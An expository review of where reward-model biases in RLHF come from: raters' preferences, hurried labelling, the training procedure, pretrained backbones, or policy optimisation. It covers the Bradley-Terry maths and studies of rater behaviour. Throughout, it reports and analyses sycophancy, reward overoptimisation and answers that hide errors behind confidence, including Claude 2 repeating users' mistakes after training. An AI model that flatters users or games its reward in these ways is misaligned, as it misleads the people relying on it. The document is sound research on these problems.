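# Whether reward model biases come from human raters or from reward learning itself

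## How a preference becomes a reward score, and where a bias can enter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on records of people's choices, then use the scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a language model, and it is used mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

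Many reward models also favour surface cues, which are features of an answer's form or manner that can vary while the substance stays the same, such as its length, its lists and headings, its agreement with the user or its confident tone. A systematic tendency to favour such a cue is a bias, whether or not it is a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and among the strongest available, for a bias towards whatever answer the user had suggested. All five showed it, though the four newer models did much better than the old one. The test used only questions where the model ranked the right answer first when the user suggested nothing. Researchers disagree about where these biases come from.

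### From two answers to a label

A language model picks each next word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Asked "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", a model might answer, "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." On another run, it might answer, "Boiled eggs are a popular and nutritious food. For a firm yolk, leave the egg in boiling water for ten minutes. When the ten minutes are up, cool the egg under the tap. This will give a firm yolk." The cook learns the same thing from both answers, but the second is more than three times as long.

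A rater compares two answers and records which is better. The answers and this label make a preference pair. To see how a bias toward confidence could enter, suppose a user asks why a bicycle clicks. One answer reads "The bottom bracket is worn", and the other reads "The bottom bracket is probably worn, though it is hard to be sure from a description." Both give the same diagnosis, but the hedge may well be accurate, so a rater who picks the firmer answer may be picking the less honest one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that a rater may choose a longer answer because it seems more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

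*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of collecting human preferences at scale. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels now usually come from people, from a language model with careful instructions (an AI rater), or from both.

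### From labels to a score

The reward model begins life as a pretrained language model, its backbone. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. To connect that number with the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

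The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x. r(x,A) and r(x,B) are the two answers' scores, and the logistic function σ converts their difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

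Training then minimises a loss, which for a single pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the lead that the model gives to the rater's choice. The logistic function converts the lead into the probability the model assigned to that choice, and the negative logarithm converts the probability into a penalty: 0.13 if the model gave the choice 88%, 0.69 at 50%, 2.13 at 12%. Training averages the penalty over all the pairs and adjusts the network to bring it down. Pairs that the model already predicts with confidence barely move it, while confident errors move it a good deal.

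The loss has no term for truth, helpfulness or length, so the network can base a score difference on any feature it can compute that correlates with the labels. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the longer answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model with exactly that difference matches the labels on length. If the difference were 1.1, the model would predict that the longer answer wins 75% of the time. This would be amplification, because the model would favour longer answers more strongly than its labels do.

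### What a pick leaves out

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the only information in such data is the probability of preferring one answer to another on a given prompt, and only for pairs that someone compared. Minimising the loss brings the model as close to those probabilities as the Bradley-Terry form permits. An exact match is sometimes impossible. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. If the preferences do fit the form, a flexible enough network with unlimited data will reproduce the probabilities for the compared pairs. The model can therefore amplify a bias in the raters' preferences only under at least one of these conditions: there is too little data, some features are easier for the network to learn than others, the preferences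 fit no single scale, or the answers are unlike any in the training set.

The label also doesn't record why a rater chose an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split among anonymous raters could come from raters who all choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite preferences, or from raters who all see a tie but must pick an answer. A 60% lean towards the longer answer is just as ambiguous. Every rater may lean slightly towards length, or a fifth of them may always choose the longer answer while the rest split evenly. Showing the same pair to the same rater twice would separate these cases, and a "no preference" button would reveal ties. Neither would reveal motive, because a rater who picks the long egg recipe twice may value thoroughness or may have skimmed it both times.

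*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for everything that affects raters' choices but that the model does not see, such as which rater made the choice, what objective the rater had in mind, and lapses of judgement. Accurate predictions do not make up for this missing information. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that learned rewards on three benchmark tasks predicted unseen preferences accurately but still produced poor behaviour when a system optimised them, even with large amounts of preference data. The rewards relied on features that correlated with the preferred behaviour but did not make it good.

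### Where a bias can enter

A bias can enter through the choice of answers to compare, before any rater sees them. Suppose a language model writes more when it knows more. Its longer answers will be better on average, so raters who care only about substance will choose them more often. The reward model may then learn to credit length, even though no rater likes length for its own sake. Quality is a confound here because it correlates with length. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the rejected answers are all plainly bad, the reward model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truth.

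Bias can also enter through the labelling, depending on who does it, under what instructions and in what conditions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because they cared about those most. The same person could reasonably rank the two bicycle answers differently under the two instructions, and the reward model was trained only on the first kind of ranking. The rater's own condition during the work may also matter, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses this.

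Individual raters' quirks seem to be a smaller problem, at least in the InstructGPT data. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the groups used for training. But this test would miss any bias that all five groups share, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

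A bias can also arise while the reward model is being fitted, even if the labels stay the same. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting. The labels were the same both times, so the training procedure itself affected the reward model. One of the main points in dispute is whether that effect pushes reward models towards surface cues in particular.

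Finally, the backbone brings biases from its earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same split in further reward models they trained on identical data, and traced it to the pretrained models' word probabilities. This is good evidence that a backbone can give a reward model biases that preference data does not easily remove. However, the finding concerns a bias toward certain words, and a bias toward length or a confident tone would need its own evidence.

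### What policy training adds

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy, the language model that is to obtain high scores from it. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the known solution to this problem in its ideal form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

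Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π is the trained policy's probability of giving it, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Training raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its score.

Training can amplify a small bias even when the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences accurately. Suppose the starting model gives each egg recipe half the time, and the reward model accurately reflects raters who choose the longer one 60% of the time. With β at 5, training multiplies the odds of the long recipe by 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, so the policy now gives it 88% of the time. A different method, best-of-N, draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With four draws, it would return the long recipe 94% of the time, however small its lead in score.

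So a policy can be far more long-winded than its raters wanted even if the reward model amplifies nothing. Optimising the policy is a separate step, and few people dispute that it amplifies cues. Shapira and colleagues tested whether it increases or decreases sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. They conclude that optimisation enlarges a bias already present in the scores and does not create one.

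Their inference from the scores back to the raters deserves more caution, because it rests on a theoretical reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which has little opportunity to add a bias of its own. Broad statements about RLHF also call for caution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, describes RLHF as dramatically enlarging a slight skew towards length in preference data. That may be true of the whole pipeline, but it doesn't show how much of the increase happened in the reward model.

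Training a policy too far against a reward model's scores eventually makes the policy worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and supplied the labels for smaller ones. As training raised a policy's score on a smaller model and moved the policy away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring the size of the dataset increases that gain by a factor of about 1.4. Experiments that use a gold model for labels can reveal errors introduced when a reward model learns from those labels, but they can't reveal a bias in the labels themselves, because the gold model's scores are treated as correct.

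### The rival explanations

One view is that raters really prefer longer, more confident and more agreeable answers, and that reward models learn this preference. Another is that raters want good answers but use length and confidence as shortcuts when the work is hurried or hard to check. A third is that reward learning turns a weak pattern in the labels into a strong one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that reward rises with length and named reward models as the dominant source of length bias, though it also described them as easily swayed by biases in the data. A fourth view is that the bias comes from the backbone, the pretrained language model on which the reward model is built. The bias may also come from AI raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that Gemma supplied under the written principles for Anthropic's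 Claude, and the reward model rewarded sycophancy although the principles discourage it. More than one of these explanations can be true, and length bias may have a different cause from confidence bias.

Each source of bias calls for a different repair. Better pay and more time per comparison would help if raters are taking shortcuts, but would do little if the training method exaggerates whatever labels it receives. A new backbone will not change what raters like. If raters actually prefer what they pick, removing the bias overrides their preferences, which may be justified but does not correct an error. A wrong guess about the source can do practical harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports on two methods of weakening the link between reward and length, one of which balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Both methods weakened the link, but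 they also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had wanted the longer answer.

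## The view that reward models copy what raters prefer

The simplest explanation for a reward model's bias is that raters have the same bias and the model learns it from their labels. On this view, the reward model favours each cue exactly as strongly as the labels do. There is a good deal of evidence that raters' choices lean towards such cues, but the claim that training passes on this bias without enlarging it rests mostly on a theorem.

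### Length and formatting in people's choices

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the chosen and rejected answers in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer. They conclude that length bias starts with human raters who like detail and that reward models learn it from them. The survey is weaker evidence about people than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one dataset and a reward model supplied the labels in another.

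A smaller experiment in the same paper is more direct. For 805 instructions, twenty-five people with expertise in language models compared GPT-4's default answers with answers it gave when asked to be concise or detailed. The concise answers won against the default 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62%. A request for detail changes the content as well as the length, so Hu and colleagues separate the information in an answer from its other qualities.

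The largest body of human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added style to the fit:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}$$

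Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two language models, and $f_k$ is a style feature, such as an answer's length or its number of list items. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as almost none. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how much a higher $f_k$ helps an answer, after controlling for which models wrote the two answers.

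Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists is probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them. If one unit of the normalised difference is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than a rival from an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time. That preference is modest, but when LMSYS controlled for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

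The regression accounts for each model's average strength but not for the quality of each answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Some of the 0.249 may therefore reflect a preference for quality. The copy view can accommodate this, because it requires only that the lean toward longer answers exist in the labels before a reward model is trained on them. But if raters are partly choosing better answers, some of that lean may not be a mistake.

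Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Positive tone helped an answer and neutral tone hurt it. In head-to-head figures on Arena's site, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models write cheerfully. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Chen, Chiang and Li suggest this is because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Those voters are getting the tone they asked for, so it is hard to call their votes labelling errors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on users' votes, which also controls for length and formatting, as well as how long an answer took to load.

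### Agreement in people's choices

Agreement with the user is harder to count than words or headings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those features.

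Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that raters chose a response by more than about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%), which is close to the effect of length on Chatbot Arena.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%. This gives the copy view some support, because a short list of readable features predicts the labels about as well as a very large network. But two models can be equally accurate and still weight a cue differently, so the similar accuracy does not show that agreement had the same weight in the reward model as in the labels.

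A preference for agreeable answers is worrying only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time on 299 test answers. The researchers applied the model to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

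| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement was small, and much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the general claim that models learn to flatter from raters. Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well, because its voters showed the strongest preference for agreement when the user's moral claim was invalid.

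The copy view can be tested by training reward models on different datasets. If it is right, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes should favour agreement with mistaken moral claims, and one trained on Community Alignment should slightly disfavour it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited only the labels and did not train reward models on them.

They also describe how sound labels could produce a sycophantic reward model. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn to reward agreement in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the underlying point that a spurious feature and a relevant one can be indistinguishable in preference data. If every user in the data is right, a reward for agreement and a reward for correctness predict the same choices. Their predictions differ only when a user is wrong. The model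 has to extrapolate to those cases, so its bias there isn't copied from the raters.

### A theorem linking labels to scores

Shapira and colleagues supply the argument that a bias in the labels passes into the reward. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. A mixed pair contains one answer of each kind. For each mixed pair there is some probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Their mixed-pair bias statistic converts each probability into log-odds and takes the average:

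$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula, $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ is a correcting one, both sampled at random from the starting language model. The quantity to explain is the reward gap Δ(x), which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

The theorem is that Δ(x) is positive exactly when B(x) is positive, provided that the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry form and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. Under those conditions the reward model reproduces the raters' probabilities, so the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choice between them. Averaging the score differences over all mixed pairs gives Δ(x), and averaging the log-odds gives B(x), so the two are equal.

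Because B(x) averages log-odds, it can disagree with a simple count of wins. Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The language model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing, and all its corrections are equally good. Nine of the agreeing answers are plausible, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for each plausible answer and −4.60 for the absurd one, so

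$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

The average reward therefore favours correction, although raters chose agreement more often than not. A 60% preference corresponds to a small difference in score and a near-certain rejection to a very large one, so one large negative difference can outweigh nine small positive ones. If raters had accepted the absurd answer 10% of the time, B would have been about +0.15. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur however often agreement wins on average, as long as it sometimes loses. Win and loss counts like those in the table above therefore don't always show the direction of the reward gap.

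Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry form. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' preferences run in a circle. B is +0.32 there, but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07. Their version of the theorem for imperfect fits is

$$\Delta(x) \ge B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the last term is 0.22. The reward is then certain to favour agreement if raters choose the agreeing answer at least 56% of the time in every mixed pair. If some probabilities are as low as 1%, as in the muscle example, the term grows to about 2 and the guarantee is of little use.

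Shapira and colleagues state only this lower bound, but the same reasoning gives an upper one: Δ(x) cannot exceed B(x) by more than the same term. This limits how much, on average, a reward model can amplify agreement if it predicts raters' choices accurately on mixed pairs. But with an average error of 5 points and the same 10% to 90% range, the term is 0.56. That is more than the lean of raters who choose agreement 60% of the time, so the bound does not rule out a reward model that doubles the lean in its labels.

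### From the scores to the policy

The other half of the theory concerns policy training. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user. For the ideal form of training described earlier, in which β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers, the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

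The covariance is positive when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. For small β, the change is roughly β·p(1 − p)·Δ, where p is how often the starting model agrees. Suppose β is 0.5 and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, so Δ is 0.41. A starting model that agrees 30% of the time will then agree about 34% of the time. One that agrees 1% of the time will hardly change, because it gives few agreeing answers for training to promote.

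With stronger training, the average gap stops being a reliable guide, as Shapira and colleagues warn. In the muscle example, if the starting model agrees half the time, training with β below about 0.1 slightly reduces agreement, as the negative gap of −0.09 predicts. But training at β = 1 raises agreement to 57%, because it almost eliminates the absurd answer, and the nine plausible ones that remain all score higher than the corrections. Best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the scores rank, raises agreement to 70% with just two draws. A policy can therefore become more sycophantic even when a few intense losses make the average reward favour correction.

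### Tests on existing reward models

The experiments by Shapira and colleagues described earlier used three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons rather than AI labels. The prompts were either factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or conversations in which the user had challenged the model's first answer. A language model wrote the answers, half under instructions to support the user and half under instructions to be accurate. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

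Best-of-N selection then moved agreement in the direction of the gap, even though it chose among answers from a different language model. The muscle example shows that agreement can rise even when the average gap is negative, so this result was not guaranteed and is informative about real reward models. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

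Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite instructions create a confound. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or assertively, and the researchers did not control for the length or sentiment of the answers. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a preference for encouragement, separate from any preference for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed results with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Best-of-N selection with that reward model made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. These results are compatible with a reward that favours agreement on some prompts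 and correction on others. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to pretraining and earlier fine-tuning.

### Whether the scores reveal the raters' bias

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy looks like a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their mathematics can't establish this because it assumes the point in dispute, using an idealised reward model that cannot amplify bias. They list this idealisation among the paper's limitations. The theorem shows that biased labels are sufficient to produce a biased reward, but not that a biased reward must come from biased labels.

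Their experiments have the same limitation, because they measured reward model scores and collected no human choices on the same answers. The positive gaps they found are consistent with raters leaning towards agreement on those prompts, but also with raters being evenly split and the backbone or the training procedure introducing the lean. Measuring B(x) directly would settle which, but ordinary preference data do not allow it, because most pairs have a single label and one choice is too little to estimate a probability. Someone would have to show each mixed pair to many raters and compare the log-odds of their choices with the reward model's score differences.

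The copy view also has to explain why raters would prefer an answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possibilities. Raters may like answers that support the user or save the user's face, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the mistaken belief and prefer the answer that matches their own opinion. If the second motive is important, the bias should be strongest when the prompt's author also labels the answers, because the author is the person most likely to hold the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by independent raters, but they did not test it.

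The existing evidence on the conjecture is indirect and mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they leaned heavily towards agreement with invalid moral claims. But the crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf also played the part of the user, and they leaned towards agreement with such claims by only 3.4 points. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, yet they still sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. Writing the prompt therefore cannot be the only reason raters make such choices, although some of these raters may have shared the misconception, and they had no internet access to check it. A proper test would ask both the people who wrote the prompts and a group of independent raters what they believed, then have them judge the same pairs of answers.

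## The view that raters take shortcuts under the conditions of the work

Raters may pick the longer or more confident answer because length and confidence are easy to see, not because they particularly like either. Comparing two answers properly takes time, and sometimes knowledge that the rater lacks. In that case, the reward model can still learn its labels accurately, but the labels poorly reflect what the same people would choose with more time or better tools. If this view is right, raters should rely less on surface cues when their working conditions improve. Very few experiments have tested that directly.

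### Why surface cues are cheap

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Survey researchers later found that some people do this when they fill in questionnaires, for example by giving the same answer to several questions in a row or agreeing with every statement. In preference labelling, a rater satisfices by stopping at the first good-enough reason to choose an answer.

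A rater can see which of two answers is longer before reading either, and can tell how fluent and confident they sound after one reading. Judging whether they are true can take more than reading, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. In the bicycle example, anyone can tell which answer sounds surer, but finding out whether a worn bottom bracket would cause the clicking takes a mechanic or a search. A rater paid a fixed sum per pair loses earnings by taking the time to search.

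People seem to check more when checking takes little effort. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants had two evidence documents for each claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents every time, and only 3 opened neither. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for raters judging whether sentences were factual. Search results and evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%, while most other kinds of help, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, made no significant difference. Both results fit the idea that raters skip checking facts because it takes effort, though neither experiment involved choosing between two chatbot answers.

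### Errors behind an assured tone

The best-known evidence that tone affects what raters notice comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked five language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to vary the tone. Four separate instructions asked for authoritative and persuasive answers, cautious and uncertain answers, simple language, and complex language. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully marked 300 answers as an expert standard. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

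| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers in every tone, and the gap widened as the answers became more authoritative. It was 5 points for cautious answers, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for authoritative ones. Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in the cautious answers but only about a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The gap also grew for statements that misrepresented the user's request, from 10 points in ordinary answers to 17 in authoritative ones.

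The researchers' figures are rough. If they spread their 300 answers evenly over the five versions, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. Still, crowdworkers reported half as many errors in authoritative answers as in ordinary ones, and nothing in the researchers' counts suggests that the authoritative answers were more accurate.

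Complex language doesn't seem to hide errors the way a confident tone does, at least in this experiment. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and Hosking and colleagues put the median pay at just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error. Probably few of them searched for much.

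Carelessness doesn't fully explain the raters' mistakes, though. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, and raters correctly scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But raters also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although neither depends on the prompt. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad overall and then reported specific errors based on that impression.

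Hosking and colleagues experimentally varied the tone of the answers, so the effect of tone on the crowdworkers' error reports is reasonably well supported. But they did not vary the conditions of the work, and the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge, time and interest at once, so the experiment can't show which of these differences accounts for the gap.

A preference label also records an overall choice, not a count of errors. When separate crowdworkers scored answers for overall quality, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did. The raters may have missed the errors, or they may have seen them and not minded much.

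### How raters read and how firmly they choose

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what raters read by blurring the text of 1,000 preference pairs from hh-rlhf, so that raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Three of the 300 raters judged each pair. Raters often decided before reaching the end of an answer, and most of the words they skipped were near the end. They skipped more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16).

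Raters who were satisficing would do this, but so would a sensible reader whose answer goes wrong in its first sentence. de Langis and colleagues found that raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed, and took this as a sign that skimming need not harm the labels. Agreement is weak evidence for that, because two raters who both skim and both pick the longer answer will agree. The study is also correlational, since it did not assign one group to skim and another to read everything.

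Raters' choices may not be very firm either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

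The swap was an experimental manipulation, but it came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the choice was wrong or that any particular cue caused it. Participants who didn't object may also have noticed the swap. Nine objected to none of the swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have found it easier to carry on, which is a different kind of satisficing.

Repeated ratings give more direct evidence that some labels contain little information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found people in an existing dataset who had scored the same exchange more than once. One scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues report that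 inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and suggest that many had no opinion until the question required one. Surface cues presumably sway people without an opinion easily, but the researchers did not test this.

### What models learn from low-effort work

If raters take shortcuts, the next question is whether a model trained on their work inherits anything. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, studied this with a different task. They paid 73 crowdworkers to write 1,225 hard multiple-choice questions about short passages from Wikipedia, and recorded keystrokes and time. From these they computed several signs of mental shortcuts:

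- low time, meaning little time spent on a question;
- low effort, meaning short questions or little typing;
- first option, meaning that the writer put the correct answer first in the list;
- copying, meaning long runs of words taken from the passage.

They also recorded whether the answer came from the first or last sentence of the passage and how often a writer reused the same wording. These measures correlated moderately with the writers' scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, so the measures probably reflect a general habit of taking shortcuts.

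Writers who scored high on the measures wrote questions that a model could more often answer by crude methods, such as matching words or guessing without seeing the passage. Models trained on their questions also did worse on other writers' questions. Training on questions from the third of writers with the highest combined score gave 83.4% accuracy on the remaining questions, compared with 86.9% after training on questions from randomly chosen writers. The figures were 84.3% and 87.4% for low time alone, and 83.8% and 86.9% for copying, while reused wording made no difference.

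A loss of about three points is modest, and the comparison is correlational, because the writers differed in ability and much else besides their shortcuts. Applying the result to reward models requires a further inference, because a question writer creates the text that the model learns from, while a rater only picks between existing texts. The study supports the general claim that workers' habits can pass into a model, but it provides no evidence about a preference for length or confidence.

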